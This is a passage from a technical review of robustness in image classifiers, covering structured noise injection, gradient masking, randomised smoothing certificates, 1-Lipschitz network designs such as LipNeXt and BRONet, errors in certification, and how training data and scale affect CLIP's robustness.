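3. Compute the covariance matrix of these changes, which describes how much each value varies and which values vary together.
4. Add Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer whenever the network runs.
5. Freeze this layer and all earlier ones, and retrain the later layers on clean images for ten epochs.

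Freezing the earlier layers prevents them from drowning out the noise with larger values.

The comparison conditions use simpler noise. Diagonal noise keeps each value's variance but removes the correlations, and unstructured noise is independent across values, with the same variance for each. Preble and colleagues rescaled all three kinds to the same average variance per value, so they differ only in how the variance is distributed and in the correlations between values.

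A layer with two values shows why the shape of the noise could matter. Suppose blur always moves both values by 1 in the same direction, up or down with equal probability. Noise with the full covariance also moves them together, so the later layers learn to ignore their sum and can still rely on their difference. Unstructured noise of equal variance disturbs the sum and the difference equally. With the full covariance $C$, the term $\sigma^2\|\nabla_h m\|^2$ in the two-class formula becomes $\nabla_h m^\top C\,\nabla_h m$. For a network that uses the difference, with gradient (1, −1), the term is 0 with the full covariance and 2 with unstructured noise. For a network that uses the sum, with gradient (1, 1), it is 4 with the full covariance and 2 with unstructured noise.

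Preble and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times with new initial weights and noise samples. They tested on the same type and strength of modification they had used to compute the covariance. The table shows some of the mean accuracies, where 1 is perfect.

| Modification of the test images | Full covariance | Diagonal | Unstructured | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD attack, size 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
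| Square attack (uses no gradients), size 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Motion blur, severity 4 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Rotation | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Black square over part of the image | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

AutoPGD is the self-tuning version of projected gradient descent in AutoAttack. For AutoPGD at size 0.166, the paper's text gives much higher accuracies than its table: 0.55 with full covariance, 0.24 with unstructured noise and 0.00 without noise. Accuracy cannot plausibly rise that much when the attack gets slightly stronger. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.55 for full covariance at size 0.10, so the higher figures probably belong to that size. The methods rank the same either way.

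How much structured noise helps against attacks also depends on the layer. With noise in the second convolutional layer and attacks of size 0.10, accuracy was 0.54 with full covariance, 0.37 with diagonal noise and 0.26 with unstructured noise. With noise in the first layer, accuracy was 0.49 with full covariance, 0.56 with diagonal noise and 0.50 with unstructured noise. Diagonal noise in the first layer therefore protected about as well as full covariance in the second. For motion blur, full covariance was clearly best in every layer tested.

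All of this lowers clean accuracy. Preble and colleagues report a significant loss that grows with the strength of the noise, but they show it only in graphs, without giving figures. The noise that worked best against AutoPGD had an average variance of 2 per value, while a variance of 0.5 was better against motion blur. If the noise is added after the layer's tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, a variance of 2 is larger than the signal's own variance can be. In that case, the small-noise formula is only a rough guide to what training does.

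Noise shaped by one natural modification, such as rotation, usually gave little or no protection against another, such as motion blur. Protection did transfer between Gaussian and impulse noise and, to some extent, between snow and brightness. Covariances from different gradient-based attacks were nearly interchangeable. Against AutoPGD at size 0.18, a covariance from images with plain Gaussian noise did better than one from AutoPGD itself (0.33 versus 0.25).

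The poor transfer makes the method hard to use, because a developer has to know the modification in advance and have modified copies of the training images. Anyone with such copies could also train on them directly. Preble and colleagues compared their method with direct training only for attacks, where adversarial training did better (0.74 against 0.57 under projected gradient descent of size 0.1). They call their method a proof of concept. Full covariance also did better at the best noise strength in a smaller experiment with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, but that experiment had four runs and tested only attacks.

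### Randomness can hide a weakness

Another problem with the results under attack is that random noise can cause gradient masking. If the network adds new noise at every pass, the gradient changes each time, so an attack that follows the gradient may miss a damaging perturbation nearby.

Suppose that for each pixel the gradient averages 0.1 in the harmful direction, with a standard deviation of 1 between noise draws. A gradient from a single draw has the right sign for only 54% of the pixels, so most of the attack's changes to the pixels cancel out. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and raises the share of correct signs to 84%. With 1,000 draws it is 99.9%. The same network would therefore look much more robust to an attacker who used only one draw. An attack with many steps does some of this averaging anyway, since the noise is redrawn at each step.

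Averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise is called expectation over transformation. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that randomised defences are effective against attackers with limited knowledge of the network but fail against those with full knowledge. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) calls defences with random elements "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and concludes that randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled reason to include it.

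The predictions also need averaging. A perturbed image may fool the network on one draw of the noise while most draws still give the right answer, and counting that as a successful attack makes the defence look too weak. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should target the average output over the noise, with enough draws to estimate it accurately. It reports that testers typically used about 10 to 30 draws.

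Preble and colleagues do not report averaging gradients or predictions over noise draws. Their ten runs measure how much the results vary between trained networks, but all ten networks could have the same undetected weakness. Their accuracies under AutoPGD are therefore best read as upper estimates, possibly well above the true values. The Square attack results do not resolve this uncertainty, because the attack selects which changes to keep by comparing outputs, and noise disturbs those comparisons too. Attacking the retrained network with its noise switched off would help to show how much of the robustness comes from a wider margin. The results for blur, rotation and obstruction do not have this problem, since none of these modifications depends on a search that noise could disrupt.

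### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing avoids the evaluation problem by proving a guarantee, so no attack has to fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy with an ordinary network, and return the class with the most votes. If the winning class has a probability of at least $p_A$ on a noisy copy, and every other class has at most $p_B$, no change to the image with an L2 norm below

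$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the result of the vote. This refers to the vote over infinitely many copies, which a real system can only estimate.

The proof shows that, among all networks that give the winning class a share $p_A$ of the votes at the original image, the one whose share falls fastest as the image moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Its share after a movement of length $r$ is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This is the formula above with $p_B = 1 - p_A$. Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance to a flat boundary from the error rate in noise. The voting classifier's prediction is guaranteed not to change within this distance, whatever the shape of the network's boundary.

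Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph get the answer "cat". The true share could be slightly lower than 90% because of sampling error, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit. With a 0.1% chance of error, the limit is about 89.7%, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.265 ≈ 0.63. If only 1,000 copies are tested and 900 get the answer "cat", the limit drops to about 86.6% and the radius to 0.55. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius is only about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 here.

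A radius of 0.63 allows one pixel value to change by more than half the brightness range. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image, each value can change by 0.0016, less than half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

Computing the certificate is slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with a graphics card of the time. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of the ImageNet images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions by altering an image so that the vote is nearly tied. Brau and colleagues still regard the amount of computation and the guarantee being only probabilistic as serious obstacles to practical use.

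Adding more noise allows certification against larger changes but destroys more of the image. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, a classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$ had 67% accuracy on clean images and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%. The underlying network also has to be accurate under heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images.

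The noise used in smoothing can be shaped, like that of Preble and colleagues. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions that certify larger changes in some directions than in others, as well as several negative results on what smoothing can achieve.

In principle, the vote could also use noise added to a hidden layer's values. This would save computation because only the later layers would have to process every noisy copy. But the certified radius would then apply to those values, and converting it into a radius for the image requires an upper bound on how much the earlier layers can magnify a change.

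## Layers with a bounded response to input changes

The Lipschitz constant supplies that upper bound. For a function $F$, it is the smallest number $L$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

If the layers before the injected noise have a Lipschitz constant of 3, a certified radius of 0.63 for their output gives a certified radius of 0.21 for the image. A developer who knows that the whole network has a small Lipschitz constant doesn't need the noise or the vote, because the scores from a single pass give a certified radius.

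### How far a layer can stretch a change

A linear layer computes $Wx + b$. The bias $b$ cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so only the matrix $W$ matters. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns the change (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Any other change is a mix of these two perpendicular directions, so $W$ stretches it by a factor between 1 and 3, and the Lipschitz constant is 3.

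The same reasoning works for every matrix. The singular value decomposition writes $W$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$. Here $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and $\Sigma$ multiplies each coordinate by a number $\sigma_i \ge 0$, called a singular value. With $z = V^\top\delta$,

$$\|W\delta\|_2^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 z_i^2 \le \sigma_{\max}^2\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

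The two sides are equal when $\delta$ points along the right singular vector for $\sigma_{\max}$, so the constant is the largest singular value. The same is true of a convolution, since it is also a linear map. ReLU has a constant of 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart.

Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network, as in the bound that Szegedy and colleagues calculated. Ten layers with a constant of 2 therefore have a combined constant of at most 1,024. The true value can be much lower. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. The product of their constants is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that finding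 the exact constant of a general network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. Designers usually avoid the problem by giving every layer a constant of at most 1, which keeps the product at most 1 at any depth.

### From a constant to a certified radius

Let $M$ be the score margin. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the list of scores by some vector $u$, whose length is at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The margin shrinks most if all of this change goes into two scores, lowering the winner by $\|u\|_2/\sqrt{2}$ and raising its rival by the same amount. The winner's lead then falls by $\sqrt{2}\,\|u\|_2$. The answer therefore cannot change if $\|\delta\|_2$ is below

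$$R = \frac{M}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

A margin of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.6/1.414 ≈ 0.42 when $L = 1$. With the ten layers above, where $L = 1{,}024$, the same margin certifies a radius of only 0.0004.

Brau and colleagues plot how the margin falls around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 at that image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34 at the same image, which corresponds to a certified radius of about 0.24.

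A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. A network that confidently classifies a malignant mole as harmless can be certified to give the same wrong answer for every nearby photograph. A network that gives every image the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no perturbation changes its answer. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only correct answers.

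### Keeping each layer's constant at one

A layer can meet the limit by shrinking everything, but this weakens the certificate. Suppose the difference between cats and dogs lies along a direction that each of ten layers shrinks to 0.8 of its length. Only 11% of the difference reaches the scores, so the margins are small, but the certificate is still calculated as if perturbations could pass through at full size. Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because all their singular values are 1. Designers can enforce the limit through the loss, the formula for the weights, or the optimiser.

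Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2$$

The penalty is zero only if $W$ is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty replaces each singular value $\sigma$ by $\sigma(3-\sigma^2)/2$. Repeated steps take a value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. But the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, and more than a few of these steps after each update would take too much computation, so $W$ ends up only roughly orthogonal. If each of 30 layers has a Lipschitz constant of 1.02, the product of the constants is about 1.8.

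In a parameterisation, the optimiser adjusts a free matrix $\theta$, and a fixed formula turns $\theta$ into weights that, at least in theory, satisfy the limit exactly. In the table, $A = \theta - \theta^\top$.

| Method | Weights | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | $\theta$ divided by its largest singular value | Largest is 1, the rest may be far smaller |
| Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) | $\theta$ with each column divided by a quickly computed number | At most 1 |
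| Cayley transform | $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ | All 1 |
| Skew-orthogonal convolution (SOC) | Exponential of $A$, computed as a truncated series | All close to 1 |
| Block reflector (BRO) | $I - 2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$ | All 1 |

For the 2 × 2 matrix above, spectral normalisation and AOL both divide every weight by 3. The singular values become 1 and 1/3, so the layer shrinks changes along (1, −1) to a third of their length.

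The Cayley transform avoids this. Take a free matrix and follow it through:

$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.7 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of $W$ have length 1 and are perpendicular, so $W$ is a rotation (by about 53 degrees). This happens for every $\theta$. Subtracting the transpose makes $A^\top = -A$, and therefore

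$$W^\top W = (I-A)^{-1}(I+A)(I-A)(I+A)^{-1} = I$$

because $I+A$ and $I-A$ can trade places in a product. The inverse always exists, since $\delta^\top(I+A)\delta = \|\delta\|_2^2$ and so $I+A$ cannot send a nonzero vector to zero. The gradient passes through the formula to $\theta$, and ordinary training works without further changes.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because making each small kernel orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. If the convolution wraps around the image's edges, a Fourier transform splits it into a small matrix for each spatial frequency, and one can then apply the Cayley formula to each matrix. Each such layer needs a forward and an inverse Fourier transform, both in training and in use.

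Lai and colleagues take the same approach with the block reflector. It reverses every direction spanned by the columns of $\theta$ and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged, so it preserves length. When $\theta$ has few columns, it needs less time and memory than earlier orthogonal convolutions. A block reflector is always symmetric, so one alone cannot produce the rotation above, although two in a row can.

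### Activations, bypasses and normalisation

Every other part of the network has to stay within the limit too. A ResNet block outputs $x + F(x)$, so if $F$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for the block is 2. Multiplying the bounds for ResNet-50's sixteen blocks would give 65,536. Batch normalisation divides by a stored standard deviation, which magnifies changes when that number is small.

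*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library of replacements for standard layers. Its normalisation layers subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. One of its skip connections outputs a weighted average of the input and the block's output, $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)F(x)$. Another passes half of the channels through $F$ and leaves the other half unchanged. On ImageNet, training with the library's orthogonal convolutions is roughly 10% slower than with ordinary ones.

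Another design subtracts the convolved branch instead of adding it:

$$x - \tau\,W^\top\sigma(Wx+b), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}$$

For a single-number input with $W = 1$, $b = 0$, $\tau = 2$ and $\sigma$ as ReLU, the layer computes $x - 2\max(x, 0) = -|x|$, which has a slope of 1 for negative inputs and −1 for positive inputs. The ordinary block $x + \max(x, 0)$ has a slope of 2 for positive inputs.

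ReLU never amplifies a change in its input, but it maps all negative values to zero, so changes between them are lost. Most 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use MaxMin, which takes two values and outputs both, with the larger one first.

### The LipNeXt block

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) enforces the limit through the optimiser, starting with orthogonal matrices and keeping them orthogonal at every update. The optimiser projects the gradient onto directions along which $W$ can move while staying orthogonal, then multiplies $W$ by the exponential of a small matrix $B$ with $B^\top = -B$. This exponential is a rotation, so the product is also orthogonal, whereas an ordinary gradient step would add a correction to $W$ and break orthogonality.

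The exact exponential is slow to compute. Hu and colleagues noticed that large models need small learning rates, so $B$ is small and the first few terms of the series, such as $I + B + B^2/2$, are nearly exact. If $B$ is a 2×2 matrix with off-diagonal entries $b$ and $-b$, the shortened series multiplies lengths by $\sqrt{1 + b^4/4}$. For $b = 0.035$, each update increases lengths by about two parts in ten million, but 100,000 such updates would add up to 2%. To correct this, the optimiser computes the singular values of each matrix after every epoch and resets them to 1.

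The block itself has five steps. Its input is a grid of positions, each with a list of channel values.

1. Add a learned number to all the channels at each position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix $R$.
3. Move a sixteenth of the channels one position up, and equal shares down, left and right. Values that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The other three quarters stay where they are.
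4. Multiply by $R^\top$, then by another orthogonal matrix $M$, and add a bias.
5. Replace three quarters of the channels by their absolute values.

In symbols, with $p$ for the position numbers, $S$ for the shift and $\sigma$ for the partial absolute value, the output is

$$Z = \sigma\big(M R^\top S(R(X+p)) + b\big)$$

The numbers added in steps 1 and 4 cancel when two inputs are compared. The matrices preserve length, the shift only rearranges values, and the absolute value never moves two numbers further apart. The block therefore has a constant of 1. The absolute value does the same job as MaxMin, because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their absolute difference.

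The shift replaces convolution as the way to mix information between neighbouring positions. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Hu and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem that a single-channel convolution that wraps at the edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image. Their proof has a gap, and the theorem fails for kernels as wide as the image. For example, on a row of three pixels, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserve every length. The theorem holds for kernels less than half as wide as the image, which covers the usual ones. A blur also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it doesn't preserve distances because it removes fine patterns.

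At the end, LipNeXt reduces each channel's map to one number by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values. LipNeXt avoids averaging because averaging over 196 positions would shrink the largest possible change 14-fold.

### Training for larger margins

With the Lipschitz constant fixed, the certified radius depends only on the margin, and ordinary training does little to enlarge the margin. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot lower its loss by scaling up its scores, as an ordinary network can, because scaling would raise its Lipschitz constant. With two classes and a margin of 0.6, the correct class gets a softmax value of only 65%.

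One common loss for these networks therefore has two extra settings, a temperature $t$ and an offset $m$:

$$\ell(x,y) = -t\,\log\Big[\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\frac{F(x) - m\,e_y}{t}\Big)\Big]_y$$

The offset lowers the correct class's score before the loss is computed ($e_y$ is a list with a 1 for that class and zeros elsewhere). Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 alone would raise the softmax value from 65% to 99.8%, and the loss would then do little to enlarge the margin. For a certified radius of 0.5, the offset is $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, the lead that a perturbation of that size could remove. The margin falls from 0.6 to −0.11 and the softmax value drops to 26%, so the loss penalizes a correctly classified image as if it were misclassified. LipNeXt uses a related loss called EMMA, which adjusts the offset for each rival class.

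Margins cannot grow for every image at once. If two images with different answers lie a distance $d$ apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than $d$, since an image within both radii would need two answers. Lai and colleagues argue for a similar limit based on the low flexibility of 1-Lipschitz networks, but their bound on flexibility includes the average norm of the training images. For CIFAR-10 that norm is about 28 at medium brightness. If the constant and the target margin are both 1, the resulting lower limit on the loss is far below zero, so the distance argument is more convincing.

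The logit annealing loss makes sense either way. It multiplies the loss above by $(1-p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the softmax value of the correct class. With $\beta = 2$, an image's loss falls to a quarter of its original value at $p = 0.5$ and to 1/400 at $p = 0.95$. Images whose margins are already wide therefore contribute little to training.

Lai and colleagues built BRONet by changing an earlier network, LiResNet, in three steps. The largest gain came from a new loss function, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Adding a pooling layer that preserves length then raised it to 37.1%, and adding the block reflector, an orthogonal layer, raised it to 37.6%.

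A loss function can also raise accuracy at one radius while lowering it at another. On CIFAR-10, a large AOL network had a certified accuracy of 49.0% at radius 108/255, compared with 42.5% for the largest BRONet. But the AOL network's clean accuracy was 71.6%, ten points lower than the BRONet's.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The two radii in the table are 36/255 ≈ 0.14 and 1. A perturbation of length 0.14 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each value by about a tenth of one 8-bit brightness step, and one of length 1 changes each value by two thirds of a step. A perturbation confined to one value could change it by 36 steps at the smaller radius and by the whole brightness range at the larger. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each radius.

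| Model | Parameters | Clean, for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

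At the smaller radius, BRONet trained on ImageNet alone is 3.6 points behind the larger LipNeXt in certified accuracy. Trained with two million additional generated images, BRONet is half a point behind, with about a 23rd of the parameters. Size, architecture and training data all vary across these comparisons, so they do not show that the LipNeXt block is better than the block reflector. LipNeXt's clearest advantage is speed. On the same hardware, the billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9 minutes per epoch, while the much smaller BRONet took 10.5. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which prevent it from using the fast low-precision arithmetic of current chips.

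The larger LipNeXt misclassifies 43% of unperturbed images. It classifies another 15.8% correctly but cannot certify them, though some of these may be robust. The published ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.1%, so the guarantee at radius 36/255 comes with a loss of 19 points in clean accuracy, and the guarantee at radius 1 comes with a loss of 35 points. For most uses, these are large losses in exchange for protection against such small changes.

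Randomised smoothing loses less accuracy. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% accuracy at radius 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. That certified accuracy is higher than LipNeXt's at a radius less than a third as large. But smoothing needed 100,000 passes per image, while LipNeXt needs one. Hu and colleagues point out that most tests of smoothing use at most 1,000 images because it requires so much computation.

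### Whether the constraint rules out good classifiers

If ImageNet had only two classes, the 1-Lipschitz constraint alone could not explain the low clean accuracy, because a 1-Lipschitz function can give the same answers as any two-class classifier, however complicated its decision boundary. The function's score for an image is the image's distance from that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an image by some amount changes this distance by at most the same amount, so the function is 1-Lipschitz. The certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary, so the radii will be tiny if the boundary runs close to the images.

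Not every kind of network can represent such a function. In 2019 Anil and colleagues showed that plain ReLU networks with limited weights cannot represent even the absolute value function without shrinking gradients somewhere. Networks that sort their activations instead of applying ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that ReLU is enough if the network has the subtracting bypasses described above. Such a layer can sort its inputs. For example, with $W = (-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 2$, the input (1, 3) gives $Wx = \sqrt{2}$, the subtracted term is (−2, 2), and the output is (3, 1). Chains of these layers can compute maximums and minimums of many linear functions. Any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces is a maximum of such minimums,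 and these functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded set of inputs.

The theorem covers only functions with one output, but ImageNet classifiers have a thousand. Murari and colleagues extend the approximation to several outputs, but the networks in that extension are not guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz. Their main theorem allows the first layer to have weights of any size as long as the whole network stays 1-Lipschitz. The usual implementations restrict that layer to a norm of 1, so the proof does not cover them. A second theorem restricts every layer and fixes the width at three more than the number of inputs, but does not limit the depth. Neither theorem shows that training would find the right weights.

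Experiments suggest that part of the accuracy gap comes from model size. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening LipNeXt fourfold raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer images, a model four times larger had higher clean accuracy (85.0% against 81.5%) but lower certified accuracy at radius 108/255 (43.3% against 45.9%).

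### Attention has no constant

LipNeXt avoids attention, the main component of vision transformers and language models, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies the input by weights that themselves depend on the input. Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number: 0, $c$ and $-c$. With all weight matrices equal to 1, the token 0 attends equally to all three, and its output is 0. If this token rises by a small $\delta$, its attention shifts towards $c$ and away from $-c$, and its output rises by about

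$$\Big(\frac{2c^2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\Big)\,\delta$$

The factor is 6.3 for $c = 3$ and 600 for $c = 30$, so no single number bounds it for every $c$. Pixel values have a limited range, so a bound exists for images, but it can be too large to certify anything useful.

Layer normalisation has a similar problem when a token's values are almost equal, because it then divides by nearly zero. Researchers have replaced the dot product in attention with a squared distance or a cosine similarity. According to Brau and colleagues, the bound for squared distances gets worse as the sequence gets longer, and no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For text, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measure a change by the number of edits, so a single pass can certify that a few edits will not change the answer.

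Randomised smoothing can certify a transformer without changing its layers, because the noise itself creates a Lipschitz function. Let $p_i(x)$ be the share of noisy copies of $x$ that get answer $i$. The proof of the smoothing certificate shows that moving the image by $r$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_i)$ by at most $r/\sigma$. The function $\Phi^{-1}(p_i(x))$ therefore has a constant of at most $1/\sigma$, whatever network casts the votes. The difference between the values for the two leading classes, $A$ and $B$, has a constant of at most $2/\sigma$. Dividing this difference by its constant gives

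$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2/\sigma} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

which is the radius of Cohen and colleagues. With $\sigma = 0.5$, each constant is at most 2, even if the underlying network has none.

### When a certificate is wrong

A certified radius has a Lipschitz constant in its denominator, so underestimating the constant makes the radius too large. Many programs estimate a layer's largest singular value with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and records how much it stretches. The estimate approaches the true value from below because no vector stretches by more than the largest singular value. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the starting vector (1, 0), the estimates are 2.24, 2.86 and 2.98, while the true value is 3. Stopping after two steps in each of ten such layers would make the certified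 radius 59% too large. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration instead, which approaches the value from above.

Mistakes in formulas do similar damage. Boissin and colleagues tested the components in their library and found that a published activation function, supposedly 1-Lipschitz, was missing a factor of $1/\sqrt{2}$. Ten such activations in a row could raise the network's Lipschitz constant to 32. Truncating a series can also cause errors. Lai and colleagues cite evidence that SOC layers, which rely on a truncated series, can have a Lipschitz constant above 1. They also found that LOT, an orthogonal layer based on an iterative square root, could lose its orthogonality even in 64-bit arithmetic.

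In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) responded to such errors by writing a certifier with a machine-checked proof that it is correct. The certifier computes upper bounds on the constants once, then checks each answer against them. Brau and colleagues recount that this work also exposed flaws in the reference program for GloRo, a widely used method for training certifiable networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than the certificates allowed.

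The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier, which fails because it computes exactly while the network it certifies rounds. Someone who controls the weights can make that certifier issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. The paper also presents a certifier that accounts for rounding in both the network and its own calculations and loses relatively few certificates as a result. The paper's tests cover dense networks, whereas LipNeXt is far larger and trained in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that its guarantee depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

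## What training data and scale change

Adding two million generated training images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on ImageNet by more than its three design changes combined. More varied training data has also produced some of the largest gains for networks without guarantees. But models trained on more data usually also have more parameters and a different architecture and training objective, so comparing finished models does not show which difference matters.

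### Which part of CLIP's training mattered

CLIP is the best-studied case. Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, CLIP scored 88.9% and the ResNet 37.7%, so CLIP's effective robustness is very high.

In 2022 Fang and colleagues tested five differences between CLIP and an ordinary ImageNet classifier as possible causes of CLIP's robustness to distribution shift: the number of training images, their source, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. This loss pulls each image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions.

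To separate the effect of the images from that of the language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for about 464,000 ImageNet photographs. They then trained a CLIP-style model on these pairs, keeping the captions and the contrastive loss but using ImageNet's images. If language made CLIP robust, this model should be more accurate under shift than its ImageNet accuracy predicts, but it was no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They concluded that the main cause was CLIP's more diverse training images, and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing. Their controlled models used far fewer images than CLIP's 400 million, so they could have missed an effect of language that appears only at full scale. Captions also make such a diverse collection usable, since nobody has to label it by hand.

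Later experiments examined which kinds of diversity in the training data matter. Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six collections of web images and found that each collection helped on different tests. Mixing collections tended to dilute the robustness of the best one. In 2023 Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed web images that resembled the test images more closely than ImageNet's own training images do. CLIP models trained on the remainder kept most of their accuracy under shift, so near-copies of the test images cannot explain CLIP's robustness. A year later they trained CLIP on natural photographs only, and accuracy on renditions fell sharply. CLIP apparently needs cartoons in its training data to classify cartoons well, but they don't have to closely resemble the test images.

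### Data, size and recipe in finished models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They call their tests attacks, but nobody searched for the worst change to each image. The tests were colour changes, geometric masks, altered objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. For each model they measured the failure rate, the share of correctly classified images that the model got wrong after the change. The best fit to the average failure rate, in percent, was

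$$137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

In a formula that includes both parameters and training images, a tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a failure rate 12.5 points lower, and a tenfold increase in images with one only half a point lower. When the formula included only the number of images, a tenfold increase was associated with a 3.2-point reduction. Most of that reduction disappeared once model size was added, because large models tend to have large training sets (the correlation was 0.59).

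This is consistent with Fang and colleagues, who also found that the number of images mattered little. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did no better. The formula only summarizes existing models, though. For example, the four DINOv2 models share one dataset, so comparing them does not show the effect of data.

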